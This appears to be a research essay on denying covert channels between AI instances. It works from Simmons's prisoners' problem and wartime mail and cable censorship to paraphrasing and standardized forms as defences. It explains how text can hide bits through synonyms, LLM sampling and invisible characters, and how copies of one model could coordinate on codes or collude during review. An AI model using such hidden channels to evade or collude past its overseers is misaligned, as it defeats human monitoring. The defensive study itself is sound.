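# Denying covert channels between AI instances: from wartime censorship to paraphrasing

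## What a hidden channel is and how it can be denied

A covert channel is a way of passing information that the designers of a communication system did not intend, or that its overseer cannot see. Such channels matter most where two parties can correspond only through an intermediary who cannot verify their loyalty, as when prisoners write home through a censor's office or civilians in wartime send cables that an official reads first. Running copies of AI models have recently begun to send each other text through software that a company controls, and researchers have asked whether the company could stop them from hiding a second message inside the first. Steganography is the craft of hiding a secret in an innocent-looking text, image or object so that nobody notices it is there. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view, so a censor who comes across a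 block of cipher can refuse to deliver it.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gave the standard description of the problem in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated cells may write to each other, but the warden's trustees carry every letter. The warden allows this because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered letter as genuine, and he insists on being able to read every letter. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape and have no other way to communicate. They must therefore hide a second message inside the readable one. Because they expect forgeries, they accept only letters they can authenticate as coming from each other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the field with this story before reviewing 148 methods of hiding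 messages in text.

According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons's prison story was partly a ruse to draw academic attention to a problem that was then classified, the verification of nuclear arms treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for instance, the number of missiles but not their location. The host country needed to be sure that the foreign equipment sent nothing else.

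Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed that a sender can pass hidden information even when the host can decrypt every transmission and check that it contains only the agreed report. Suppose the cipher has two encrypted forms for each report. Both decrypt to the same report, so the host's check passes whichever form is sent. The receiver knows both encryption keys and can work out which form arrived. If one form means 0 and the other means 1, the sender's choice of form conveys a bit, even though the report itself hides nothing.

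### Forty synonyms, forty bits

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. The pair of ciphers carries one bit per report. Ordinary prose offers many more such choices. A letter might have 40 places where either of two synonyms would do, such as "begin" or "start", or "large" or "big". Sender and receiver agree beforehand that the first word of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1. The sender can write the letter in 2 to the 40th power ways, about 1.1 trillion, without changing its meaning, and her choice gives the receiver 40 bits. At five bits per letter of the alphabet, that is enough to spell "Plymouth".

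Forty bits is the maximum, and a letter would usually carry fewer because synonyms are seldom equally common. Anderson and Petitcolas warn that a sender who chooses between pairs such as "can" and "is able to" must not shift their usual frequencies so far that the censor notices. If she normally prefers one option in each pair nine times in ten, and keeps to that habit, each place carries only about 0.47 bits and the whole letter about 19. Short machine-written texts can carry far less. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) had two small language models write answers of up to a couple of hundred words, then tried to hide synonym-coded messages in them. About a third of the answers had no usable place, and the rest carried between one and four bits each. The study used a strict rule that a human letter writer would not face: a substitution could not change the number of word fragments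 into which the model divides the text.

A sender can hide a message without a list of code words. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a sender whose word processor computes one bit from each finished sentence by a secret formula and beeps if that bit is not the next one in her message. It beeps at about every other sentence, and she rephrases the sentence until it stops. Because the hidden bit depends on the whole sentence, even a complete dictionary of synonyms would not help a censor find it.

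### Detecting a message and denying it

A censor can try to find a hidden message or ruin it. The technical literature calls a censor who only watches a passive warden, and one who alters the messages an active warden. A passive warden has to tell a letter that contains a code from an innocent letter by the same writer. An active warden can deny the channel without knowing whether a code is present. He only needs to know where the sender had a free choice, such as the wording, and make that choice himself.

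Language models have made detection harder. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word and then drawing one at random. Because an encrypted message looks like a string of random digits, a sender can use its digits to make the draw. A receiver who has the same model, prompt and key can recover the digits from the words. Yan and colleagues list several schemes of this type in which every word keeps exactly the probability it would have had without the message, so a censor who has only the text has no statistical difference to find. They also note that most methods that hide messages by generating text could be adapted to large language models, but most detection methods have not yet been.

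None of this protects the message against rewriting. The receiver in such a scheme has to recompute the model's probabilities from the exact words the sender wrote, so one replaced word can corrupt the decoding of everything after it. A scheme may therefore be undetectable without being robust.

To measure what happens when denial depends on detection, Dimgba and Williams used the same model to rewrite either every response or only those a detector had flagged. Rewriting everything destroyed nearly all the synonym-coded messages. When the detector was set to leave innocent text alone, selective rewriting destroyed almost none of them, because the detector hardly ever triggered a rewrite. A more sensitive setting caught most of the messages but also caused about a third of the innocent responses to be rewritten. The codes were simple and not designed to survive rewriting, so the near-total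 success of rewriting everything is a less secure finding than the gap between the two policies.

Rewording can remove a hidden message and still deliver the open one only if the receiver has to accept whatever the intermediary delivers. The prisoners in Simmons's example authenticate their letters, so the receiver would reject a reworded letter as a forgery, and the warden would lose the open message along with the hidden one. A family that gets a censored cable has to accept what it is given, and so does an AI model whose only input is the text that its operator's software passes on.

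### Rewording, redaction, standardization

Rewording keeps the meaning of a message but replaces its words and syntax, so the sender no longer controls which synonym appears, which clause comes first, or whether there is one long sentence or two short ones. The 40 word pairs still appear in the letter, but they now reflect the censor's habits or chance. The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" in a cable was rewording it by hand. A language model that rewords text in this way is called a paraphraser.

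Redaction means removing parts of a message before delivery. It takes away the sender's choice of whether to include something optional, such as a row of crosses under a signature, an aside about the weather or, in computer text, something no reader would see. Dimgba and Williams hid bits in invisible formatting characters, using one character for 0 and another for 1. A filter that deleted these characters closed the channel completely without changing any visible words, but it left every synonym code intact. A censor who relies on a single operation such as redaction removes only one kind of choice, and the sender can still use others.

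Standardization forces messages into a fixed form with few free choices, such as a printed card with boxes to tick or a record with set fields in a set order. The sender can then no longer hide a message in the length, layout, sequence or most of the wording. Two letters with the same meaning may still differ after rewording, but perfect standardization turns them into the same text. Anderson and Petitcolas explain this using data compression. Messages with the same meaning form a class, and a compressor that preserves only meaning needs to keep a single representative of it. Anything the sender encoded by choosing one member of the class over another is lost.

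Even after these measures, the sender can still choose the content. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a short story that hides a message in the towns it mentions and the order in which they appear. The censor would have to rework the plot to remove it. Even on a form, somebody chooses which box to tick. For complete denial, they say, the censor must understand the communication as well as the correspondents do, and the content must be cleanly separable from the spare choices around it so that he can replace those choices with noise. If the two can't be cleanly separated, he can narrow the channel but not close it, and the question becomes how many hidden bits a rewritten text can still carry.

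### Copies of one model

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI model as the core component of an AI system that turns inputs into outputs. For a language model, this is largely its weights, the numbers set during training. An instance is one running copy of the model, and many instances can share the same weights. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) tie an instance to the user who started it and to one context window, the text the model is working from at that moment. This is roughly one chat session, but a new instance begins if the user regenerates a reply. They consider instances causally independent unless they interact or act on something they share, such as the same person's bank account.

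AI instances mostly interact by exchanging text. When a job is too long for one context window, or would go faster with several instances working at once, one instance may create others, give each a part of the work and read their results. An instance may also read notes that an earlier one left, or check another's work before a person relies on it. A hidden message could do particular damage in such a check, because the instance that wrote the text could use it to tell the reviewer what to let pass.

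Human conspirators normally have to agree on a code before the warden separates them, but copies of one model might not need to. Identical weights produce identical probabilities from identical input, so the code one copy would pick as the obvious choice is likely to be the one another copy would pick. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. For example, if two people must name the same number between 1 and 100 without conferring, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, yet people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

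In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave problems of this kind to more than 20 language models. They reused multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and told each model that it would score only if another language model chose the same option. On their index, where random picking would give 1, people had reached 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Meta's Llama models reached 2.24 and 2.50, and the Qwen models reached 1.92 and 2.14. Models from the same family agreed substantially more often than a mixed group did.

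Picking "Saturday night" from a list of five times is much simpler than agreeing on a cipher. Some of the agreement came from crude habits, such as choosing the first option, and letting a model reason for longer did not improve agreement. So the experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that the same options stand out to related models, which can use this to coordinate without communicating. It did not test whether they could build a working code on that basis.

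### What the evidence has to answer

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that counting the bits that still get through can mislead when judging a method of denial. He starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which has to send its owner a copy of the bill and can hide some of the data in the exact amount. Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any channel that can't be removed. Schroeder de Witt replies that a smaller leak doesn't necessarily mean less harm if the sender and receiver can reason about each other. If both already know which fact about the customer would be the most damaging, such as a certain diagnosis, they don't have to use any capacity to specify it, and a single bit can convey whether it is true.

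The author argues this rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that a tight cap on capacity still protects the customer when the harm is spread over many bits of a record. But the argument does mean that how worrying a figure such as "three bits per page" is depends on what three bits could trigger.

Blanket rewriting also alters innocent messages, and the harm falls mainly on people with nothing to hide. A paraphraser may drop a qualification or blur an exact figure, and a form leaves no room for information its designer did not foresee. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, therefore judge a rewriter by how much hidden information it removes and how good the answer still is afterwards.

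Roger and Greenblatt also consider which model should do the rewriting. They worry about information hidden in choices between words that serve the reader equally well, and their defence is to have a second language model paraphrase the text. This model must be trusted, and too weak to read the code and carry it over into the new wording. They think a weaker model can still paraphrase well, since paraphrasing an answer is often easier than writing it. A stronger rewriter might preserve more of the meaning, but if it is another copy of the sender, it may pick out the same features of the text as the sender would, and could carry the code into the paraphrase.

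## The historical record: how wartime censors reworded, removed and replaced

Britain and the United States both censored private mail and cables in the two world wars. The censors were in much the same position as Simmons's warden. Almost everyone who wrote was innocent, and the censors had to deliver most of what they opened. They looked for hidden messages, but they also changed, cut, copied or refused letters and cables without knowing whether a hidden message was there.

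### A letter's path through the station

*Censorship*, by the historian Henry Irving (2024), recounts that British censors in the First World War began with mail for enemy countries and eventually handled almost everything that entered or left the British Isles. The United States opened its main censorship station in New York in November 1917. *M. I. 10*, a history of the censorship section that US Military Intelligence compiled in 1919, reports that examiners decided how closely to read a letter largely by the name on the envelope. They thoroughly examined nearly all mail to or from people on the British, French or American suspect lists. Without such lists, examiners had little to guide them. A British officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Dansey, warned in a lecture that a censor who was not kept informed by the intelligence branch "does not know what to look for".

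An obvious way for spies to get around the lists was to write through an intermediary. A German agent in South America could write to an inconspicuous person in Denmark, Holland or Scandinavia, who copied out the letter and sent it on to Germany. To the examiner, it looked like a social or business letter between two unknown people.

Irving uses British files to reconstruct the routine of postal censorship in the Second World War. Staff took a sample of letters out of the mail and gave them to examiners in bundles of twelve. An examiner checked the address, slit the envelope, looked for hidden writing and read the letter. Examiners sent harmless letters on and passed anything of security or intelligence value to a duty assistant censor, who could remove a passage, "condemn" the whole letter or hand it to the security services. Another branch kept a watch list on card indexes, which held 1,681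 names in April 1941.

*Civil Censorship* (1965), a postwar manual for occupied territory from the US Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force, describes the steps in more detail. It sets out a settled procedure, which wartime stations may not all have followed. Clerks sorted the letters alphabetically by addressee and checked them against the watch list, then did the same by sender. Letters that matched went to a special unit, which retrieved earlier records on the same people. At the ordinary tables, the examiner inspected each envelope for pinholes and odd marks, noted both names and the postmark, and opened one letter at a time. He put a small lamp inside the empty envelope to reveal any writing on it, and then read the letter. Passing the letter was the only action he could take on his own authority.

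Detecting secret ink required chemists, and early in 1918 the Americans set up large laboratories in New York and Washington that tested letters in two stages. A minor test, which did not spoil the letter's appearance, showed whether someone had moistened or otherwise treated the paper before writing on it. If so, a major test brought out any ink but altered the stationery beyond repair. Censors therefore could not find out for certain what was on the paper and still deliver the letter unnoticed. Myron Fox, a historian of military mail, says in PBS's *Censorship!*, an interview from 2000, that censors kept back soldiers' letters they had tested with special chemicals to keep the testing secret.

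In a May 1945 memo on three years of intercepted agents' letters, Pierce (1945) stressed that recognizing a suspicious letter depended on many things besides chemical tests for secret writing.

### A cable's path

A cable was easier to alter than a letter because the addressee never saw the sender's paper. The censor could change the words before transmission without leaving a hole or a smear.

Under the 1965 manual, the company handed over copies of each cable. Clerks decoded any authorized commercial code and checked the watch list for the sender, the addressee and every name in the text. If the censor couldn't understand a passage, he could have the company ask the sender or the addressee what it meant, but a query before delivery might alert the addressee that the censors were holding the cable. Anything that seemed to contain a hidden message went to analysts. Otherwise the censor chose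 from a fixed list of actions: pass the cable, delete part of it, delay it, return it for correction, cancel it, suppress it or send it by another route.

After a deletion, a typist copied out the remaining text. The sender still paid for the original number of words, but the office took care to keep that number, which stood in the cable's header, from the addressee. A header giving twenty words above a text of fourteen would have revealed the deletion.

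Delay appears on the list because some messages can survive any change of wording. A declassified cryptography text published by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, gives the example of two correspondents who have agreed that "Package sent today" means three troop transports have left. A censor could change it to "Parcel dispatched today" and the receiver would still understand. But if the cable arrives a week late, the ships are a week further on and the information may be worthless.

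### Changing the words

British censors in the Second World War reworded some telegrams, although the 1965 list does not include rewording. Irving writes that they read most telegrams and passed them unchanged, but altered the wording of those they considered a minor risk.

The best-known example from the First World War is the story of a cable from Sweden to New York that read "Father is dead". A British censor changed "dead" to "deceased", for no reason he could have explained. Soon afterwards, the same censor handled a reply that read "Is father dead or deceased?"

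Futility Closet, a website of historical curiosities, reproduces the story from "Our Dear Friend, the Censor" in the magazine *American Printer* of June 5, 1917. The passage names no sender, addressee or censor, gives no date for the cables and does not explain how the magazine learned of them. Its writer admits not knowing what "dead" stood for and attributes the change to a "hunch". The story reads like a joke, and without the cables it has to count as an anecdote. The article is better evidence of what people believed. By mid-1917 a writer outside the censorship could expect printers to understand why a censor might swap one synonym for another.

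The story does illustrate the use and limits of substitution. The censor kept the sender's chosen word from the receiver, but she could tell that something was wrong, presumably because "deceased" was not in her code, and she was free to ask. If both words had been in the code with different meanings, she would have unknowingly acted on a false message. Her question also gave the censor the evidence he had lacked, since few people who have just lost their father would care which of the two words was used. A more careful spy would have asked for the message again by some other route. To keep the original wording from the receiver, the censor has to control the reply and the alternative routes as well as the original cable.

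In a less famous case, documented in a file, Irving reports that a telegram from London to Basel raised the alarm late in 1944 because it seemed to contain a coded message about a German town behind Allied lines. It turned out that a British censor had altered the text and accidentally arranged the vowels in a mathematical sequence. Once an office starts to reword messages, nobody can tell without the original whether an oddity came from the sender or the office. Under the 1965 manual, stations kept both the original and the new version of any cable from which they had deleted something.

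Rewording suited cables much better than letters. A censor who reworded a handwritten letter would have had to either forge the writer's handwriting or deliver an obvious typed substitute. Removing material from letters was far easier.

### Cutting and withholding

According to Fox, censors in the American forces generally cut out a short offending passage or blacked it out with ink, but confiscated the letter if the passage was long. Feller, a wartime censor whose recollections Seton Hall University has published, said that she and her colleagues removed forbidden information "literally with a razor blade".

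This kind of redaction removes what the examiner recognizes as dangerous, such as the name of a town or the strength of a unit. The rest of the letter reaches the reader exactly as written. A code spread through the whole letter may lose only a few characters, and a code made of a single innocent-looking phrase will probably lose nothing, because the examiner has no reason to cut it.

Cutting is also visible, and Britain and the United States differed in how much they told the sender. The British thought people should know when a censor had interfered. They stamped letters that passed through the system and sent undeliverable ones back with a slip giving the reason. American military censors returned very few soldiers' letters and did not always tell the writer that they had kept one. Fox mentions men whose letters were repeatedly confiscated for sexual language and who apparently never realized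 it. Telling senders is fairer to innocent people, but it also lets a spy learn which of his methods failed.

A censor who had broken a code might prefer to let messages written in it through. *Code Duel with Enemy*, an August 1919 newspaper report in Papers Past, says that a young Cambridge professor in the British postal censorship at times lulled his German opponents into a false sense of security. The newspaper may have embellished its story about the department, which had just closed, but the reasoning is sound because a channel the enemy trusts can be more useful to the censor than one he has shut.

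### Banning what examiners could not check

Both wars brought laws against hidden writing. The US Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 made it a crime to use "any code or other device" to conceal a message's meaning from the censor. Under the law of December 1941, the penalty for evading censorship was up to ten years in prison, a fine of $10,000 or both, according to *The war on words*, a history of the US Office of Censorship (McDaniel, 1972). But a censor had to find a code before anyone could punish its author, so it was simpler to ban whole kinds of content in which a code would be hard to see.

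Prisoners of war faced the tightest rules. In 1917 the US government drew up terms for German prisoners' mail, which became the basis of its camp regulations. Prisoners had to write in a plain hand, on one side of the paper and in one of twelve listed languages, without ciphers, marks or shorthand. If the camp rejected a prisoner's paper, it had to give him some of its own, which incidentally made it harder to use paper treated for secret ink. The camp could also delay all mail by ten days. Post cards had separate rules, and the authorities could require a card of their own design.

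After the Second World War, the Allies applied similar bans to a whole population. The *Censorship Regulations for the Civilian Population of Germany* (1947) covered everything people sent into, out of or within the territory under military government. They banned shorthand, Braille, crossword puzzles, chess problems and other games, music manuscripts, chain letters, scrawls and unintelligible drawings, as well as codes and secret inks.

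A chess problem shows why a censor might want to ban something rather than reword it. Suppose a problem uses ten different pieces: the king, queen, one rook, one bishop and one knight of each colour. They can be placed on the board in 64 × 63 × ... × 55 ways, enough to encode about 59 bits, compared with 40 bits for the letter with forty synonyms. The real figure is lower, because the position has to be legal and look like a problem worth solving. An examiner can't paraphrase the problem to remove a hidden message, because moving a bishop by even one square may destroy the solution. He has to refuse the whole problem or let it through with any message intact.

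The list also included verbatim confirmations of earlier letters, cables or telephone calls. Businesses ordinarily confirmed cables by post, and a spy could have used this practice to undo a censor's rewording. If the censor changed "dead" to "deceased" in a cable, a confirming letter that said "dead" would still give the receiver her code word. The regulations also prohibited reusing envelopes that bore censorship stamps or labels, which could have made an unread letter look as if an examiner had passed it.

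Wartime censors restricted some communication because they couldn't check it. American soldiers from immigrant families often wrote home in Polish or Italian, and Fox says that these letters usually went undelivered because the typical censor didn't understand them. VCU Libraries' *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters*, a 1942 pamphlet of voluntary rules, asked radio stations not to air telephone calls because there was no way to vet them in advance.

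Much of what looked suspicious was harmless. *Document of the Week* (Hall, 2025) describes a letter from a Spanish convent in Lisbon to one in Britain during the Second World War. It was written largely in little pictures that stood for words or parts of words. For example, a drawing of a wound (*herida* in Spanish) between the letters K and S stood for *queridas*, "dear". British censors kept the letter as an example of a code, although its contents were innocuous.

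### Photographing the letter

Censors could also deny a channel by delivering a copy in place of the original. The largest system that did this, the American V-Mail of the Second World War, existed mainly to save space. The US War Department's *Photomail Operation* (1945) describes how it worked. The sender wrote on a special sheet, 8½ by 11 inches. A company officer read letters from soldiers overseas, and a censor at the V-Mail station examined mail from the United States. A laboratory then photographed the sheet on a roll of film and sent the film, usually by air, to a second laboratory, which printed the letter at about a quarter of its original size. The addressee received the print. Filming cut the weight and bulk of the mail by about 98 percent. The first laboratory kept the original until the second had made a good print, so that it could film the letter again if something went wrong.

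We Are The Mighty's *Here's how WWII's V-Mail prevented espionage* credits the system with defeating invisible ink, microdots (photographs shrunk to the size of a full stop) and tiny printing. It is a popular article that cites no wartime records, so it is weak evidence that anyone ran V-Mail for this purpose or caught a spy with it. The mechanism is plausible, though. Ink that doesn't show up on camera leaves no mark on the film, and printing that is barely legible with a magnifying glass will probably not survive reduction to a quarter of its size. This protection applied to every letter V-Mail filmed, whether or not anyone suspected the writer, and it required almost nothing extra because the army wanted the film anyway.

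The system had two gaps. The photograph preserved every word in its original order, so a code in the wording got through. And where a station had no filming equipment, the army sent on the original sheets, with whatever was on the paper. A spy could not easily have predicted when that would happen, but the form gave no protection unless a laboratory photographed it.

### The Pryor letters

John Pryor, a sub-lieutenant in the Royal Navy, became a German prisoner after Dunkirk and wrote to his family in Cornwall. According to NPR's *World War II Code Is Broken, Decades After POW Used It*, his letters also contained coded information for British intelligence about munitions dumps and sunken submarines, and requests for maps, German money and identity papers to help prisoners escape. After passing through German censorship, the letters went to MI9, the British intelligence branch that dealt with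 prisoners of war, which decoded them and forwarded them to the family.

In one letter, Pryor was pleased to have had two letters about his cousin's "latest event" and remarked how happy the cousin "must undoubtedly be". The passage hid information about the submarine HMS *Undine*. To decode it, MI9 took the first letter of each word, grouped these initials in threes and looked up each group in a three-dimensional table, which the prisoner had to memorise. If each group gives one letter of the message, the passage's 22 words can hide seven letters, enough for the six in "Undine". MI9 recognised letters containing code by certain words or a line under the signature.

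A code of this kind withstands a censor's razor blade better than it withstands rewording. A censor who changed "happy" to "glad" would have altered one initial and spoiled one group. Adding or dropping a single word near the beginning would have put every later group out of step. Photographing the letters would not have affected the code. The code only required the words to arrive as Pryor had written them, and the German censors let them through unchanged.

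Hiding messages made some letters awkward, and intelligence officers warned relatives that they would "read a little strangely", according to Pryor's son. W. Preston Corderman, the American chief postal censor in the first year of the war, thought such letters fairly easy to spot. SOFREP's *The War Department’s Military Intelligence Division (MID) Censorship School* quotes his claim that one could judge "by the tone of a letter" whether it concealed something. The letters from Cornwall's prisoner had an odd tone but still got past the German censors. The censors were probably reading a foreign language, in which awkward sentences are harder to notice.

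The failure is known only because the letters survived. Pryor forgot the code after the war. About seventy years after he wrote the letters, his son mentioned them to a military intelligence expert at Plymouth University, and they worked out the code again with a historian and a mathematician.

### Paraphrasing to protect a cipher

British officials also paraphrased telegrams to protect the cipher, rather than to destroy a hidden message from an author they suspected. Alec Muffett's *1947* reproduces a warning from a British document of that year. Anyone who needed to pass the text of a deciphered secret telegram to people outside the British or Allied government services had to paraphrase it first.

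An enemy who listened to British radio traffic would have had the enciphered version of the telegram. If a ministry then gave the exact wording to a newspaper, the enemy could compare the two and try to work out the key, which would unlock every other telegram that used it. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack. A paraphrase gives the public the telegram's meaning without the exact wording the attack relies on. Muffett notes that the Germans suffered from something similar in the war, because their regular weather reports were so repetitive that codebreakers could guess the wording.

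The warning made an exception for messages sent by one-time pad, a cipher that uses a new random key for each message. An enemy who had both versions of such a telegram could recover its key, but the key would be useless to him because no other message used it.

Cable censors paraphrased messages in case the receiver was reading a code in the exact words, whereas cipher clerks did so because an eavesdropper might use the exact words to find a key. In both cases, the opponent needed the original wording but honest readers did not.

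### What the files can count

In 1972, McDaniel put the surviving records of the US Office of Censorship at more than 500 cubic feet, most of them still closed to him. The National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets* lists correspondence, memoranda and reports on how the Office planned and ran its operations. The nuns' picture-letter comes from a file that British censors compiled towards the end of the war to record the codes they had found.

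Such a file is a good guide to the tricks that failed, but it can't give a success rate, because examiners had no record of which letters they passed as harmless were actually coded. *M. I. 10* reports that comparatively few intercepted letters revealed the plans of the enemy or of neutral countries. Perhaps few people sent such letters, or the threat of censorship deterred them, or most of the letters got through. Corderman was confident in his ear for tone, but he too could check it only against the letters he had stopped.

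Rewording is even harder to assess than detection. A censor who found a code could record it. But when he changed a word and ruined a code he had not noticed, nobody in the office knew he had succeeded, and he would have made the same change to an innocent cable. Only the correspondents could have told the difference, and spies seldom wrote back to question the wording. An office could have measured its performance by posting coded letters of known content, then counting how many its examiners stopped and how many could still be decoded on arrival.

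## The historical record: printed cards and fixed-length forms

Wartime censors could limit what people wrote in the first place, instead of altering finished letters and cables. If a form gives the sender a fixed number of choices, anyone can count them and work out the most information a sender could hide, without having to catch any spies. The best-known example is the Field Service Postcard, which the British army issued to its soldiers in the First World War.

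### A card with the sentences already printed

The soldier wrote the address on one side of the card. The other side had a list of printed sentences. He crossed out those that did not apply and added the date and his signature. The sentences on a September 1916 card in the Canadian War Museum include "I am quite well", a sentence about being in hospital with the alternatives "sick" and "wounded", and "I am being sent down to the base". With other lines, the soldier could acknowledge a letter, telegram or parcel, promise a letter, or complain of having had none. A warning at the top reads, "If anything else is added the post card will be destroyed."

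Soldiers had a good reason to accept the form. According to an official statement in Dominion's *Messages from the Front* (1914), a New Zealand newspaper report from that October, all letters from the troops faced strict censorship, and the free card avoided the resulting delay. According to the Postal Museum in London, soldiers received two cards a week, and the army post office gave the cards priority during heavy fighting. In one week of 1916, 677,450 cards reached Britain.

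The museum believes the cards could pass without censorship. The Big Note's *British & French Army Field Service Post Cards* (2020) argues that this makes no sense, and that the cards went through the censors quickly because any addition was easy to spot. On either account, nobody had to judge the tone of a page of prose. The army did not always enforce the rule against additions. It allowed Christmas and New Year greetings, and The Big Note shows a card from December 1916 that got through with a whole sentence added by its sender. A limit on what a card could convey, calculated from its printed text, therefore applies only to cards that somebody checked.

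### Fourteen phrases, fourteen bits

The 1916 card has fifteen pieces of text that a soldier could cross out separately. One of them, "I have received your", means nothing unless "letter", "telegram" or "parcel" follows, which leaves fourteen independent choices. Each phrase is either crossed out or left standing, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, combinations. The card can therefore carry at most 14 bits, one bit short of three letters of the alphabet at five bits each.

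Most of those combinations would look absurd, such as a card describing a man as both quite well and in hospital wounded. A soldier could sensibly report on his health in ten ways. He could leave it out, say he was well, or say he was in hospital, sick or wounded, with either, both or neither of the two hopeful endings. He could say or not say that he was going to the base, and promise or not promise a letter. He could report on the post from home in sixteen consistent ways. Multiplying 10 by 2, 2 and 16 gives 640 sensible cards, or about 9.3 bits. A soldier who also wanted his family to be able to believe the card had fewer to choose from.

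The soldier could also vary more than which phrases he crossed out. The 1916 card has a blank for the date of each letter, telegram or parcel received. A mother knows when she posted her letter, so only she would notice a wrong date. The soldier could also cross out a phrase with one line or two. If he could pick from 30 dates, each of the three dated items would have 32 possible states (left in with one of 30 dates, or crossed out with one line or two), which is five bits. Each of the other eleven phrases would have three states, or about 1.6 bits. This raises the maximum from 14 bits to about 32, and a choice between four ways of signing his name would add two more.

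One soldier, James Hendry, crossed out parts of phrases instead of whole ones. On his card, now in the Postal Museum, he declares himself well "and hope to be for a long time". He made this by joining half of one of the hospital phrases to the end of the complaint about letters. The card has 56 printed words, so a sender who could cross out each one separately could send up to 56 bits, more than in the letter with forty synonyms.

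The calculation is therefore accurate only if it counts every choice the soldier could make. A clerk could have restored the 14-bit limit by copying the soldier's selection onto a new card with uniform lines and no dates, much as software can copy data into a fixed message format. The army instead forwarded the original card with the soldier's pencil strokes.

### Owen's double line

The poet Wilfred Owen, an officer on the Western Front, agreed with his mother that a double line through "I am being sent down to the base" would mean he was advancing to the front, according to Ransom Center Magazine's *Postcards from France* (2012). The Ransom Center, an archive at the University of Texas, holds more than a dozen of his cards, and the magazine reproduces one from 1917 with the sentence crossed out twice. Paul Fussell's book *The Great War and Modern Memory* (1975) made the story widely known,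 and Futility Closet's *Chin Up* (2015) quotes the passage.

An examiner would have thought the second line was there to make the crossing-out clear. It carried only one bit, but that was enough because Susan Owen already knew what question it answered, as in Schroeder de Witt's example of the diagnosis.

Owen could tell her more in an ordinary letter. The University of Oxford's archive describes one from January 10, 1917, in which the word "mistletoe" was a signal to start reading the second letter of the first word on each following line. Those letters gave his location. The archive places his regiment at Serre. Spelling that name takes 25 bits at five bits per letter, and fourteen choices between one line and none provide at most 14 bits.

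By late 1918 Owen feared that his mother would take any field card as a sign that he was in the front line, so he wrote to her on October 29 that in future a card would be "no proof" of it. His choice to send a card, a letter or nothing could itself tell her something, and no redesign of the card would have changed that.

### Messages by number

In the Second World War, families and soldiers could cable each other in numbered stock phrases. TIME's *World War Numbers for Love* describes the British service for forces in the Near East, in which "61, 32" stood for "You are more than ever in my thoughts. All my love dearest." The American version followed in 1942 and, according to TIME's *Army Navy Morale Censors Butt Out*, covered 150-odd situations. Number 85 announced a son and number 86 a daughter.

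The governments promoted these cables as a cheap way to send affection, and the limit on hidden messages was a by-product. A sender who picks three different texts out of 150, in any order, has about 3.3 million possibilities, or 21.7 bits. The cable office could have cut this to 19.1 bits by always sending the numbers in ascending order, with little loss to the family, who would have read the same three phrases. TIME's example has 61 before 32, so senders could apparently choose the order.

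### Twenty-five words

The 1965 manual from the Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force allowed a much freer form. Censors in occupied territory could restrict family correspondence to one standard form a month, with 25 freely chosen words.

The Red Cross had carried messages of the same length in the Second World War. Guernsey Museums' *Red Cross Messages* explains that they were the only legal link between the occupied island and the outside world. The limit rose from 10 words to 25, and both German and British censors read every message. Ephemeral Treasures' *The Channel Islands at war*, a collector's account, puts the average round trip at four months. It also describes how Red Cross staff in Britain at first condensed people's letters into 25 words. That would have left senders with almost no control over the wording, but demand reached a thousand messages a day, and by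 the end of 1940 people could buy the form for a shilling and fill it in themselves.

People who wrote their own words had to follow rules. A leaflet in the IBCC Digital Archive's *Instructions for reply* forbids naming towns and warns that the censor will stop even a remark like "Jack gone East". It also tells people not to cross anything out, which would have prevented Owen's method.

The rules still left room for private meanings. Collections WA, an online catalogue of Western Australian collections, has an exchange in which Arthur and Queenie end with "Chins up" and their parents reply, "Have fine spiders awaiting your return. Keeping Chins down." Each message is exactly 25 words long, including names. The catalogue suggests that the wording is humorous and perhaps has a hidden meaning. Two censors passed the reply, presumably without being able to tell whether it had one.

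How much information 25 words can carry depends on how unpredictable English is. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the American mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess a text letter by letter. The more often they guess correctly, the less information each letter adds. He concluded that a letter adds roughly one bit when the reader has seen the previous hundred letters. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a similar figure using a language model, about 3.7 bits for each word fragment of three or four characters.

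An average English word has 4.5 letters, so 25 words with spaces take up nearly 140 characters, or about 140 bits at one bit per character. This estimate is probably too low, because a short message gives the reader little context for guessing the next character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the information per character keeps falling as the preceding text gets longer, even after thousands of characters. Shannon also calculated 11.82 bits per word for words chosen independently at their usual frequencies. That gives nearly 300 bits for 25 words, and a real family message should fall between the two estimates.

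These bits cover everything the message conveys, both open and hidden. A sender could use them all for a code only by giving up control over what the message appeared to be about. The limit is also less firm than the card's. If the censor passes nonsense, 25 words chosen with equal probability from a vocabulary of 8,727, where Shannon's frequency table ends, carry 327 bits. Names or invented words would raise the total further.

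How often people may write matters as much as the length of the form. A soldier who sent two field cards a week could pass about 120 bits a month through the fourteen phrases alone, not far below the lower estimate for one monthly form of 25 words. Papers Past's *Cables to Soldiers* gives six words as the old cheap rate from New Zealand, which could carry up to about 70 bits. The three stock texts that replaced them at the same price carried fewer than 22 bits, although they made a longer message.

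### Familygrams

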